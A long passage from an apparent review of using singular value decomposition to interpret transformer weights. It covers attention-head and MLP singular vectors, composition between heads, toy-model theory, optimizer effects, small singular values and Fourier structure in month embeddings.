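Molina (2023), in *Traveling Words*, read both the left and right singular vectors of the OV matrices in three layers of the smallest GPT-2. He found no readable heads in the first layer, one in the sixth, and nine of 12 in the last. In one of these heads, most pairs of singular vectors concerned jobs or industries. For example, the input "Dairy" led to the output "USDA", the US agriculture department.

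This trend arises partly because the procedure ignores the layers in between. Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, measured the effect in Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model. They added write directions from a variant of the SVD to the residual stream and compared the resulting changes in the logits with the scores predicted from the unembedding. In the last layer, the rank correlation was about 0.91 for MLP directions and 0.75 for attention directions. For MLP directions in the first six layers, it was between −0.03 and 0.07. An early direction with an unreadable list may still have a clear function, because later layers can respond to it in ways that the unembedding doesn't show.

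Millidge and Black had much less success with QK matrices. They suggested that these matrices handle syntax and position more than meaning, as in heads that attend to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. Molina found a few clear QK pairs, such as one in the first layer that linked programming terms to "Python". In the last layer, the query sides had themes similar to those of the OV matrices, but the key sides had no clear pattern.

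The 2022 study also tested the directions' causal effects by removing them. Removing the "fire" direction from one head lowered the probability of "fire" after a prompt that strongly suggested it, and the effect was much larger than that of removing the head's other directions. Removing the "ice" direction raised the probability of "fire". But removing one direction from one head or MLP rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many components contribute to the same prediction.

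### Communication between heads

A direction can matter because a later head reads it, even if its token list makes no sense. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) looked for such connections in GPT-2 small, using a task whose mechanism earlier researchers had worked out. Given "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". A mover head copies a name from the text, and inhibition heads in earlier layers steer the mover head's attention away from the repeated name.

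To measure how strongly an earlier matrix W₁ feeds into a later matrix W₂, they started from an existing measure, the composition score:

score(W₁, W₂) = ‖W₁W₂‖ / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the summed squared entries. For whole matrices, the heads known to interact didn't reliably score higher than random heads. Merullo and colleagues therefore split W₁ into its SVD terms and scored each one separately. One term of an inhibition head scored five standard deviations above that head's average term.

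The improvement follows from how the score is calculated. For a single term s·uvᵀ, the score is ‖vᵀW₂‖/‖W₂‖, which measures how strongly W₂ reads the direction v and doesn't depend on s. The squared score of the whole matrix is the average of the terms' squared scores, weighted by s². If 64 terms have equal s, and 63 of them score 0.1 while one scores 0.5, the whole matrix scores only 0.117, barely more than if all 64 had scored 0.1.

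They then removed the high-scoring terms one at a time. They measured inhibition as the mover head's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the other name. Removing the highest-scoring term from one inhibition head generally reduced this difference by 7–14%, although the removal had little effect for one of the four heads. Keeping only the highest-scoring term in each inhibition head reduced the average difference from 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping only the term with the largest singular value reduced it to 0.04, so inspecting only the largest terms would have missed the mechanism.

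These directions carry information about position. Merullo and colleagues could make the mover head avoid either the first or the second name, regardless of which names the sentence contained, by replacing a head's output with a multiple of one write direction. In another test, swapping the components' activity between paired prompts reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 97.5% on average and reversed it in 35% of cases. A vector that other researchers had optimized for the same task did only somewhat better than these SVD directions, with 111.5% and 45.1%.

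The same directions help the model find an item in a longer list. In a second task, the prompt named several objects and then all but one of them, and the model had to supply the missing one. Merullo and colleagues varied the strengths of three inhibition directions and found that different regions of this three-dimensional space made the mover head attend to different objects. Choosing the region for the correct object raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. With eight objects, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieved with four. This shows that the directions influence which object the model picks, but it isn't a practical way to fix the model, because the researchers had to know the position of the right answer. With nine or ten objects, the regions became small and began to break up, which may be why the model struggles with long lists.

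The method did not work for every connection. Merullo and colleagues found no term that stood out between a head that attends to the previous token and an induction head, which uses that information to continue repeated sequences. In a second model, Pythia-160m, they found an inhibition head with one dominant term. They recovered much of the known GPT-2 mechanism from the weights alone, but started from a component whose function they already knew.

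### Several functions in one head

Merullo and colleagues studied messages between heads. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi looked inside single heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small for the directions that a task needs. They gave every SVD term an adjustable weight between 0 and 1, then trained these weights to keep the model's predictions close to the originals while making the sum of the weights as small as possible. In the OV and MLP matrices, they gave low-weight terms activations from a similar prompt with a different answer instead of removing them, so that later layers still received realistic inputs.

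| Task | Directions kept | Accuracy, reduced and full model | Same answer as full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the recipient | 8.7% | 70% and 79% | 77% |
| Choose "he" or "she" | 3.2% | 75% and 77% | 86% |
| Complete a later year | 4.8% | not given | 33% |

Keeping the selected directions preserved the model's predictions better than keeping those with the largest singular values or keeping random ones. The last row is weaker evidence that a few directions are enough, but any later year counts as correct in that task, so a different answer may still be right.

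Ahmad and colleagues then examined one mover head through its QK terms. The first term gave the opening token of a prompt values 20 to 25 times larger than it gave the other tokens. The seventh scored names at 3.5 on average and verbs such as "went" and "gave" at −4.4. The 28th responded to names, often more strongly at their first mention. These descriptions are based on responses to prompts from one task. The learned weights show that the terms matter for that task, but they don't establish that the descriptions capture what the terms contribute.

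The pronoun task shows that a direction's top tokens and singular value can be a poor guide to how the model uses it. One OV direction in the last layer had the top tokens "herself", "Her", "her", "hers" and "She", and a singular value of 22, compared with 4 to 9 for the other pronoun directions. Both wrongly suggest that it was the model's main direction for female pronouns. Its learned weight was almost zero, and its average activation was 0.755 for prompts about men and 0.774 for prompts about women. The direction can raise the scores of female pronouns, but it does so about equally for both kinds of prompt, so it can't help the model choose between male and female pronouns.

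Other directions did distinguish the two cases. For each of these directions, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the activation with the average for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5% of the model's "he" answers to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" answers to "he". Doubling the directions' singular values raised these rates to 100% and 67%, and multiplying them by five raised both to 100%.

The results without amplification are the most informative. The researchers added each change to the final residual stream, just before the unembedding. At that point, a large enough multiple of a vector whose top tokens are "she" and "her" will make "she" the answer almost by definition, so the 100% rates largely repeat what the token lists already showed. Changing the activations by a realistic amount tests whether the model normally relies on these directions. It evidently does for "he", but for "she"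 it must have had other evidence that the intervention did not remove.

### Attention heads as channels

Token lists depend on the unembedding, so they are a poor guide to early layers. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead describes singular vectors by the texts that activate them. The study covers ten models with up to 32 billion parameters, but most of the detailed results come from Llama 3.2-1B, which has 512 attention heads.

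An attention head can be treated as a gated channel between two tokens. Information flows only if the attending token matches the query side of a QK term and the attended token matches both the key side of that term and a read direction of the OV matrix. The OV terms then determine what the head writes.

To find which words activate these directions, Cho and colleagues inserted 800 words into 150 questions and measured how far each word moved the model's answers from the average. Specific words, such as the names of famous people, had larger effects than general ones such as pronouns. The stream vectors of these specific words also had larger projections onto the leading directions of the attention heads, especially the key and OV read directions. This suggests that specific words tend to supply information and general words tend to receive it.

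A language model wrote a label for each of the top three query, key and OV read directions in every head, and an automatic test measured how well each label predicted which texts would activate the direction. In one head of layer 11, a query direction was labeled as cultural and religious festivals, and the matching key direction as months, holidays and seasonal events. These labels scored 0.96 and 1.00, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives 0.143. One of the head's OV read directions responded to pumpkin spice and Halloween. When Cho and colleagues set the singular value of the festival QK term to zero, the attention from a later "pumpkin" to an earlier "Halloween" weakened, as expected from the labels. The head also had a QK pair unrelated to holidays, for place names and phrases such as "from" followed by a place.

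The label scores alone don't show that the directions are meaningful because, as Cho and colleagues point out, automatic labelling also produces plausible descriptions of random features. For evidence of function, they rely on the ablation, which changed the head's attention in a few chosen examples. They didn't measure how often the labels predict such effects or whether the model's answers change. Many other singular vectors scored zero, possibly because their functions are too abstract for a label based on the wording of a text.

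### MLP weights

MLPs are harder to decompose because they are larger and contain a nonlinear function. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) divide MLP weight matrices into what they call detector–effector units. In each unit, one singular vector detects a pattern in the input and controls how strongly a second vector contributes to the output. They then measure each unit's direct contribution to the model's prediction. On GPT-2 models, this method identified the main pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train an auxiliary network.

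The best-known of those methods is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The SVD needs no training, and it works on the model's own weights instead of an approximation. *From Weights to Concepts* adds that autoencoders trained on similar data can produce entirely different dictionaries. However, an autoencoder's dictionary can have more entries than the stream has dimensions, while the number of dimensions limits how many directions an SVD can give.

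Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a single SVD of a whole MLP matrix summarizes it poorly. Their alternative, tiled SVD, divides the 9,216 neurons of each Gemma-2-2B layer into blocks of 512 and computes a separate SVD of each block's output weights. They ran the model on Wikipedia text and measured the average share of the MLP's output energy that falls on each direction, minus the share for a random direction. In layer 12, this was 0.122 for tiled SVD, 0.015 for the whole-matrix SVD and 0.018 for individual neurons.

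However, the average can be higher when directions overlap. The default settings give 18 blocks with two directions each, or 36 in all. The 36 directions from a whole-matrix SVD are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1 and their average can't exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. Their average of 0.015 means that together they hold about 54% of the output energy. The tiled directions' shares add up to about 4.4, which is possible only if many of them point in nearly the same direction and count the same energy repeatedly. The comparison therefore doesn't show that tiled SVD describes the output better. The blocks in tiled SVD also depend on the neurons' arbitrary numbering, so renumbering the neurons would change the result.

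Their finding about Gemma's MLPs is more useful in practice because it shows that the SVD of a matrix can be misleading if the network always rescales that matrix's output before using it. In these MLPs, a second set of neurons acts as gates that multiply the values of the first set. The raw weights of the first set failed the tests, but passed after the researchers multiplied each neuron's weights by the average value of its gate.

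Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* handles nonlinear functions by fixing the input. For a single text, a linear map can reproduce the model's predicted output embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³, and the map's singular vectors give token lists in the usual way. The method works on Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models. But each text needs its own map, so the results describe how the model handles that text, not what its weights do in general.

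Individual neurons are also a serious alternative to singular vectors. Millidge and Black turned to singular vectors partly because most neurons' token lists had no clear theme. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and used neurons to trace the parts of a network behind particular outputs. A clear token list is neither necessary for a neuron to be useful in causal analysis nor enough to make a singular vector relevant to a task.

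### Signs, devices and normalization

The sign of a singular direction is arbitrary, but both ends can have a function. An OV term writes vᵢ when its input matches uᵢ and −vᵢ when the input points the opposite way. In one GPT-2 head, fire and ice lay at opposite ends of the same direction, so reading only one end would miss half of what that term does. To make tables easier to compare, Molina consistently kept the sign that brought the write direction closest to the embedding of some token.

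Recomputing the SVD after an edit can also reverse the signs of singular vectors, so a list of tokens may seem to have disappeared when it has only moved to the other end of the ranking. Millidge and Black had to display both ends to check that their edit had removed only one direction.

TransformerLens' *SVDInterpreter*, which extracts singular vectors from OV and MLP weights, gives different results on different devices because of numerical instability, according to its documentation. A reversed sign is harmless, but rounding differences can also mix vectors with nearly equal singular values and so change their token lists. One can check for this mixing by adding a little noise to the matrix and repeating the procedure.

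According to the same page, the tool's default settings don't reproduce the 2022 results very well. A likely reason is how the tool handles layer normalization, which rescales the stream before each attention block and MLP and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. By default, TransformerLens folds these factors into the next weight matrix. This leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the matrix's SVD, as rescaling ReLU units does.

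Folding the normalization's factors into the matrix is usually better for read directions, because the folded matrix shows what is done to the normalized stream. The final normalization has its own factors, which affect the token lists of write directions, so lists from two studies may not be comparable if the studies treated these factors differently.

Biases, the constants that a layer adds to its output, raise a similar problem. Ahmad and colleagues included them by adding an extra input that always equals 1, with the bias as its row of weights. This raises the maximum rank of an OV matrix in GPT-2 small from 64 to 65. An extra input of 10 with a tenth of the bias would give the same output but different singular vectors, so the choice of 1 is a convention that can affect which direction comes first.

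Many newer models, including Llama, use rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. The matrix that determines the attention score then changes with the distance between two tokens. Merullo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, because no single QK matrix describes such a head. Cho and colleagues omit the rotation from their QK decomposition for Llama, so it is exact only for a token attending to itself. Their QK labels are therefore best treated as hypotheses to test by ablation in the running model, which includes the rotation.

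## When singular vectors match features and when they do not

Features are directions in activations that represent something and that the network uses. The SVD of a weight matrix uses no text, labels or activations, so it isn't obvious why its directions should match features. One possible reason is that training builds the weights from singular vectors of the data.

### Linear networks learn one singular mode at a time

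*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies a linear network with one hidden layer, whose output is W₂W₁x. The paper assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so what the network learns depends only on the input–output correlation matrix, which records how strongly each input goes with each output. Each term of this matrix's SVD, called a mode, links an input pattern to an output pattern.

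If the starting weights are small and suitably aligned, the modes grow independently. Let c be the strength with which the network has learned a mode whose singular value is s. Then

τ dc/dt = 2c(s − c),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Growth is slow while c is small, speeds up, and stops when c reaches s. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s. Suppose two modes have singular values 4 and 1 and both start at one millionth. The stronger mode reaches half its final strength after 1.9τ, when the weaker one has reached less than 0.005% of its own. The weaker mode gets halfway only after 6.9τ.

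Simulations that started from small random weights followed these curves closely. A network with tanh functions also did so on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warned that this was "likely to be problem dependent".

When training ends, the weight matrices are

W₁ = R D Vᵀ  and  W₂ = U D Rᵀ,

where the columns of V and U are the input and output patterns of the modes, D contains the square roots of their singular values, and R is an arbitrary set of perpendicular hidden directions. These products are already SVDs. An observer who decomposes W₁ therefore recovers the input patterns without seeing any data.

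But a mode of the data can be a real stage of learning without being a feature. Suppose the data contain two features whose input patterns are perpendicular and whose output patterns are 60 degrees apart. As in the similar example in the first section, the singular values are √1.5 and √0.5, and the modes' input directions lie along the sum and the difference of the two input patterns. The network learns the sum mode first and takes about 1.7 times as long to learn the difference mode.

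Attention models can also learn in stages. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyzes a model trained from small weights and finds that, in the first stage, two of its matrices quickly align with a single rank-one direction. The query and key matrices stay small throughout this stage, so the result doesn't explain what a QK matrix eventually learns.

### An attention head with known features

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) studies QK matrices using a toy model whose features can be observed directly. The model has 20 features in a ten-dimensional space, and each token is a sum of randomly chosen features. Training adjusts the feature directions and an attention head together. One part of the loss penalizes errors in recovering a token's features, and the other penalizes attention that differs from a chosen target.

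Without the head, the features settled into ten pairs of opposite directions, which keeps interference between them low. Franco and colleagues then trained the head to attend when the query token contained one particular feature and the key token contained another. After training, the QK matrix had one large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector matched the first feature, and the right one matched the second. Both features had also become perpendicular to all the others.

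The result also held in a model with 100 features in 50 dimensions, where the head had to respond to 20 pairs with different target scores. Every pair matched its own singular vectors, and the singular values were in the same order as the target scores. The alignment persisted when the number of features, the width of the head or the random seed changed. It failed when each feature appeared in fewer than about 4% of tokens, which was too few for the head to learn the pairs.

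Rotary position embeddings make the effective QK matrix depend on the distance between tokens. In a version of the toy model with these embeddings, the singular vectors of the matrix for distance zero still matched the features, including one pair whose target score varied with distance.

### What the theorem says about the singular vectors

Franco and colleagues also proved a theorem about a head that should respond to only one feature pair, x₁ in the query token and y₁ in the key token. Ideally, its QK matrix Ω would give this pair a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. That is generally impossible with more features than dimensions, but the matrix with the smallest summed squared error is

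Ω = (C_X⁻¹x₁)(C_Y⁻¹y₁)ᵀ.

Here C_X is the sum of xxᵀ over all features that can occur in the query token, and C_Y is the same sum for the key token. The matrix above has rank one, and its singular vectors are proportional to the "whitened" features C_X⁻¹x₁ and C_Y⁻¹y₁.

A two-dimensional example shows what whitening does. Let the query features be x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.5, 0.87), which lie 60 degrees apart. Then C_X⁻¹x₁ is (1, −0.58), which is perpendicular to x₂ and 30 degrees away from x₁. This vector detects x₁ well because x₂ cannot trigger it, but the token represents x₁ along a different direction, so the words nearest to the vector may differ from those nearest to x₁. Multiplying the singular vector by C_X recovers x₁, a correction that Franco and colleagues call anti-whitening.

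Franco and colleagues used a scaled version of the matrix above to generate the target attention, then proved that a head trained on those targets has exactly one optimum, the same matrix. The theorem therefore shows only that training recovers a solution made of whitened features when the targets were generated from that solution.

If the features spread equally in all directions, C_X and C_Y are multiples of the identity and the singular vectors match the features exactly. A second theorem bounds the error when the spread is uneven. It measures the unevenness of C_X and C_Y by the most that each matrix, suitably scaled, lengthens any unit vector. When both are equally uneven, the bound is informative only up to an unevenness of about 0.11. Franco and colleagues estimated values between 10 and 55 in GPT-2 small, using sparse autoencoder directions in place of the unknown features.

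They therefore tested uneven features by fixing the feature directions in the toy model, stretching them along one random direction and training only the head. Even when the unevenness was close to the highest value measured in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75, and anti-whitening raised it considerably. However, a random direction in ten dimensions has an average best match of about 0.61 among ten perpendicular vectors, so 0.75 is a fairly modest result.

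Singular vectors are always perpendicular, so they can match several features at once only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. Franco and colleagues suggest that features move apart to reduce reconstruction errors. During training, a singular vector first aligned with one feature, and the next feature then abruptly became perpendicular to the matched one. Their supporting theorem applies to a loss with an explicit penalty for overlap between features, so it mostly confirms that such a penalty has the expected effect. The evidence that features become perpendicular without this penalty comes from the toy model.

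### Sparse attention decomposition

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a real language model, so researchers can't compare singular vectors with features directly. But if singular vectors match features, a head that responds to a few features should compute its attention score from a few SVD terms, because a term is large only if each of the two tokens has a large component along its own direction in that term.

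In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, Franco and Crovella (2024) looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small. For each pair of tokens, they defined noise as the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. The relevant terms changed with the prompt, so one can't choose them from the weights alone.

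In 2026, Franco and colleagues refined the measurement by decomposing the attended token's score minus the average score of the other tokens, because adding the same number to every score leaves a softmax unchanged. They gave Pythia-160M one sentence from the task of naming the recipient and examined 12 heads that earlier researchers had linked to the task. By the end of training, one to four terms were typically enough to equal or exceed the score difference. Most GPT-2 heads also needed few terms across 128 prompts. Some Pythia heads needed many, possibly because they respond to more features.

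The count alone is weak evidence because terms can cancel. Suppose 33 terms equal +1 and 31 equal −1. Their sum is 2, so two terms are enough to match it, even though all 64 have the same magnitude. The same problem affects the 2024 rule for separating signal from noise.

A second measure avoids this problem. Franco and colleagues divided the square of the terms' average size by the average of their squares, which gives 1 if all terms are equally large and 1/64 if only one of the 64 is nonzero. In Pythia, this value fell during training. The fall disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values, so a few large singular values can't explain the sparsity. In several heads, the largest contributions came from terms with some of the smallest singular values.

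The rotation control shows that training matched the head's directions to the tokens it receives. But rotating the singular vectors also changes the QK matrix, so the control doesn't compare the SVD with other ways of splitting the same matrix into 64 terms. Showing that the SVD's terms are the right ones would require that comparison.

### More features than dimensions

An SVD can't return more directions than the rank of the matrix, so when features are in superposition, some of them may be combined in the same singular vector or not appear at all.

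Franco and colleagues tested this by giving a toy head five dimensions and between five and ten feature pairs to detect. The head kept separate singular vectors for the pairs with the highest target scores and put all the remaining pairs on the one with the smallest singular value. It could no longer distinguish those pairs, and could respond to the query feature of one combined with the key feature of another. Most singular vectors still had a single meaning, but the SVD itself does not show which ones.

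The residual stream may contain thousands of features while a given head uses only a few of them, which partly answers the objection that superposition makes the SVD useless. The sparse decompositions fit this view, but only for the prompts tested. A head could use three features on one prompt and three different ones on the next, and the total across all texts could exceed 64.

Overlap is a problem even when there are few features. In the earlier example, two query features lie 60 degrees apart. If the head must detect both equally strongly, and each has its own key feature perpendicular to the other's, the whitened detectors lie 120 degrees apart. Singular vectors must be perpendicular, so the SVD returns the sum and difference of the detectors instead. Anti-whitening turns these into x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, which are still mixtures. The correction works for a single query-key pair, the case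 the theorem covers, but it can't undo mixing between pairs.

This would not be a problem if the features became perpendicular, as they did in the toy model, but that model had only one head. In a real transformer, many heads and MLPs read the same residual stream, and a direction can be perpendicular to the features one head uses but overlap with those another uses.

### Near-equal singular values and the Muon optimizer

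When singular values are nearly equal, small changes in the weights can rotate their singular vectors. Franco and colleagues mostly avoided this problem in their experiments with several feature pairs by giving each pair a different target score. If the targets were equal and the features perpendicular, the head could work just as well, but its singular vectors could be mixtures of the features.

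This may matter more now that many developers use the Muon optimizer. PyTorch lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon or a variant, and *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) adds DeepSeek-V4. Before updating the weights, Muon replaces all nonzero singular values of the momentum matrix, a running average of gradients, with approximately 1, so the update has about the same strength in each of the corresponding singular directions.

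Dragutinović and colleagues compare ordinary gradient descent with a simplified Muon in the kind of linear network that Saxe and colleagues studied. Under the simplified Muon, the singular values in each layer all grow at the same constant rate, so weaker modes finish first. A mode is complete when the product of its singular values in the two layers reaches its final value s, which takes time proportional to √s. For modes with final values 4 and 1, the weaker mode finishes halfway through. Until then their singular values are equal, so the SVD can't separate them. Afterwards the stronger mode keeps growing, and both modes end training with the same values as under gradient descent.

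In other cases, the effect lasts. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network in which seven encoders and seven decoders share a hidden layer. Each encoder represents the same four numbers with its own vectors, and training covers only some encoder-decoder pairs. With stochastic gradient descent, the shared hidden matrix had approximately rank four, and the network also worked on unseen pairs. With the simplified Muon, the network memorized the training pairs, and its hidden matrix had a much higher effective rank. An SVD could reveal the shared structure only in the network trained with stochastic gradient descent, because the other network never learned it.

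Measurements on transformers are mixed. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports that Muon spreads energy more evenly over singular directions than Adam does, throughout training and across random starts. In small experiments, *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026) found that AdamW concentrated the weights of a language model in few directions, but not those of a vision transformer.

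Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *NuMuon*, found less difference between Muon and AdamW. They trained a 0.6-billion-parameter language model with each optimizer and tracked the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. In the MLP matrices, it was only somewhat higher with Muon than with AdamW, and far below the maximum with both. Stable rank was also low in Kimi K2 and Moonlight, two large models trained with Muon.

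A matrix with low stable rank can still have tied singular values. For example, a matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of about 2, but the SVD can identify only its first direction. The gaps between neighbouring singular values matter more than any summary of the whole spectrum. The studies above measured how evenly energy is spread, but they did not measure whether Muon makes individual singular vectors harder to interpret.

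### Important directions with small singular values

It is tempting to read only the terms with the largest singular values and treat the rest as noise. Random-matrix theory offers a way to check this. If an m × n matrix with m ≤ n is large and has independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation σ, nearly all its singular values lie between

σ√n(1 − √(m/n))  and  σ√n(1 + √(m/n)).

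The Marchenko–Pastur law also gives their distribution between these limits. For an MLP matrix four times as long as it is wide, the range is 0.5 to 1.5 times σ√n, so training can produce outliers at either end. For a square matrix, the lower limit is zero, so outliers can appear only above the upper limit.

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared the weights of BERT, Pythia and Llama with this baseline. Query matrices had many large outlying singular values, while attention output matrices stayed close to the random prediction. Some MLP matrices had outliers at both ends of the spectrum. To check whether the outliers were related to the data, they compared each singular vector with the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. In one BERT layer, singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum had a best match above 0.5, whereas a random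 vector in that 768-dimensional space would typically reach about 0.12.

They then sorted the singular values of each matrix by size, split them into ten equal groups, and set one group at a time to zero in all matrices of the same type. In Pythia's MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth raised the model's prediction error more than removing a group from the middle. The final version of *Small Singular Values Matter* reports that removing the values that deviate from the random prediction does far more damage than removing those that fit it.

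A small singular value can matter because the effect of a term also depends on its input. A term with singular value 0.5 and a typical input component of 10 adds 5 to the output, while one with singular value 1.5 and an input component of 1 adds 1.5. Staats and colleagues point out that in a non-square matrix all singular values start above zero, so training can weaken a direction by shrinking its singular value. A small singular value may therefore be a result of training.

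Fine-tuning makes the small singular values more important. Staats and colleagues found that removing the smallest tenth from BERT hardly changed its accuracy on yes-or-no questions if they fine-tuned the model afterwards, but sharply reduced it if they had fine-tuned the model first. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether small singular values are safe to remove.

A matrix can match the random baseline and still have structure, as in Mehendale and Chopra's modular addition network. A network can also depend on a matrix that is random. In an appendix, Staats and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting weights. They then removed small singular values from the first two layers of each classifier until the remaining ones added up to 20% of the original sum. The fully trained classifier's accuracy fell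 from 53.5% to 50%, while the frozen one's fell from 46% to chance, because its later layers had learned to rely on details of a random matrix. If removing a term damages a network, then the network needs that term, but the term may not contain anything learned.

### Alternatives to an SVD of the weights

The simplest remedy for misleading singular values is to include the activations. If C is the average of xxᵀ over a layer's inputs, an SVD of WC^(1/2) ranks directions by how much they contribute to the layer's outputs on those inputs. In the example above, the term with singular value 0.5 would move ahead of the one with 1.5, provided the two input components are uncorrelated. Sule and colleagues' analysis of descrambling uses the same product, and Dolatabadi and colleagues note that some methods for compressing language models also use activation statistics. The result depends on the texts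 used to estimate C.

Weighting doesn't separate overlapping features. In the earlier example of a matrix that writes two features 60 degrees apart, if each feature appears alone in half of the inputs, C is a multiple of the identity on the plane they span, so the weighted SVD is the same as the ordinary one and still returns the sum and the difference. A Fourier basis can't separate overlapping features either, because its waves are perpendicular and their number can't exceed the length of the axis.

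Bilinear layers, which Pearce and colleagues used in their digit classifiers, give each output its own matrix and therefore its own eigenvectors. This partly avoids the limit on the number of directions, because eigenvectors for different outputs can overlap and together can outnumber the input dimensions. Eigenvectors for the same output must still be perpendicular.

Sparse autoencoders have neither restriction, so they could recover the two features in the 60-degree example. Franco and colleagues object that sparse autoencoders take a lot of compute to train and are trained without regard to the weights. A direction that is common in the activations may be one that no later layer uses.

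Bushnaq and colleagues developed parameter decomposition in 2025 and applied it to language models in 2026. Their 2025 method learns components that add up to the original weights, and trains them so that each input needs as few as possible. The 60-degree matrix can be written as a sum of two rank-one terms in infinitely many ways, and this condition selects among them. If the features appear one at a time, splitting the matrix by feature requires only one term per input, whereas the SVD always requires both. The method can therefore find directions that aren't perpendicular and more components than the matrix's rank. Unlike an SVD, it needs data and its own training run, and the result can depend on the training setup.

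## Fourier patterns in embeddings of numbers, dates and positions

The order of the rows in a language model's embedding matrix is usually arbitrary, but some sets of tokens have a natural order. Selecting only the rows for the twelve months, the years from 1700 to 2020 or the numbers from 0 to 999 gives a smaller table with an ordered axis. Tables of position embeddings are already ordered. Waves often appear in these tables although nobody put them there, and an SVD sometimes finds them without any information about the order.

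### Months on a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace such waves to how often words appear near each other in text. Their proofs concern word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from these pair counts alone. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur close together, and Pᵢ the overall frequency of word i. The statistic that matters is

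Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)),

which is positive if the two words occur together more often than chance. Training approximately factorizes the matrix M. Each dimension of the embeddings is one of M's leading eigenvectors, multiplied by the square root of the size of its eigenvalue.

Now suppose that the value for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February score the same as November and December. The 12 × 12 block of M for the months is then circulant. If the embeddings have enough dimensions and M has no negative eigenvalues, the dot products between the month vectors reproduce this block. Its eigenvectors are Fourier waves, so the left singular vectors of the month rows are Fourier waves too. Once we subtract the average month, month m has the coordinates

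√(2/12) · [√λ₁ cos(2πm/12), √λ₁ sin(2πm/12), √λ₂ cos(4πm/12), √λ₂ sin(4πm/12), …],

where λₖ is the DFT of the block's first row at k cycles per year. The first two coordinates put the months on a circle. The SVD fixes each cosine and sine pair only up to a rotation, so January can land anywhere on it.

In Wikipedia, M falls off roughly exponentially with the interval between two months. If σ is the decay length, on a scale where the whole cycle has length 2, the amplitude at k cycles is approximately

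aₖ = √(2σ / (1 + π²σ²k²)),

and this becomes exact as the number of evenly spaced items grows. Slow waves are therefore always stronger than fast ones.

These unequal amplitudes let the SVD find the waves. Suppose the association between months halves with every two months of separation, and the contributions of this January, the next one and so on are added up, as in the theory. The singular values for one to six cycles per year are then in the proportions 1, 0.59, 0.43, 0.35, 0.32 and 0.31. The yearly wave holds 55% of the energy, and its singular value is far enough from the others that moderate noise can't mix it with another frequency. But in He and colleagues' modular addition network, all frequencies were about equally strong, so the SVD could return any mixture of them. The same problem could affect the fastest waves of the months, since the last two values are almost tied.

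The predicted circle appeared in word embeddings that Karkada and colleagues trained on Wikipedia and in the language model Gemma 2 2B. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measured the fit on a smaller Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. Averages over all pairs of months the same interval apart explained 87% of the variation in the statistic. The first four components of the embeddings matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 after shuffling the months.

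The evidence from Gemma concerns activations, not weights. Karkada and colleagues recorded the residual stream after prompts such as "The month of the year is May", and the later layers can change what the embedding matrix supplies. For example, the other meaning of "May" pulls it off the circle, but with this prompt the distortion faded from layer to layer. The theory correctly predicted the frequencies and relative amplitudes of the waves, but it fails to predict their overall scale because the real M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones.

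### The circle without month pairs

Karkada and colleagues then removed the information that the theory seems to depend on by setting the statistic for every pair of months to the value expected by chance. When they kept the 1,000 leading dimensions for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in calendar order.

Their explanation is that many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" occurs more often near "August". If N seasonal words are spread evenly over the year, their N × N table is circulant, and the gaps between its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to N. Erasing the month pairs changes only 144 entries, however large N is. The leading eigenvectors hardly move when the gaps are much larger than the change, by a bound similar to Wedin's.

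A smaller experiment supports this. With the month pairs still erased, adding ten strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the circle, but adding the number words from "one" to "seventeen" was not. The SVD can therefore recover the order of a set of words by using words outside the set. A Fourier transform of the months' own co-occurrence table could not do this here, because erasing the pairs emptied that table.

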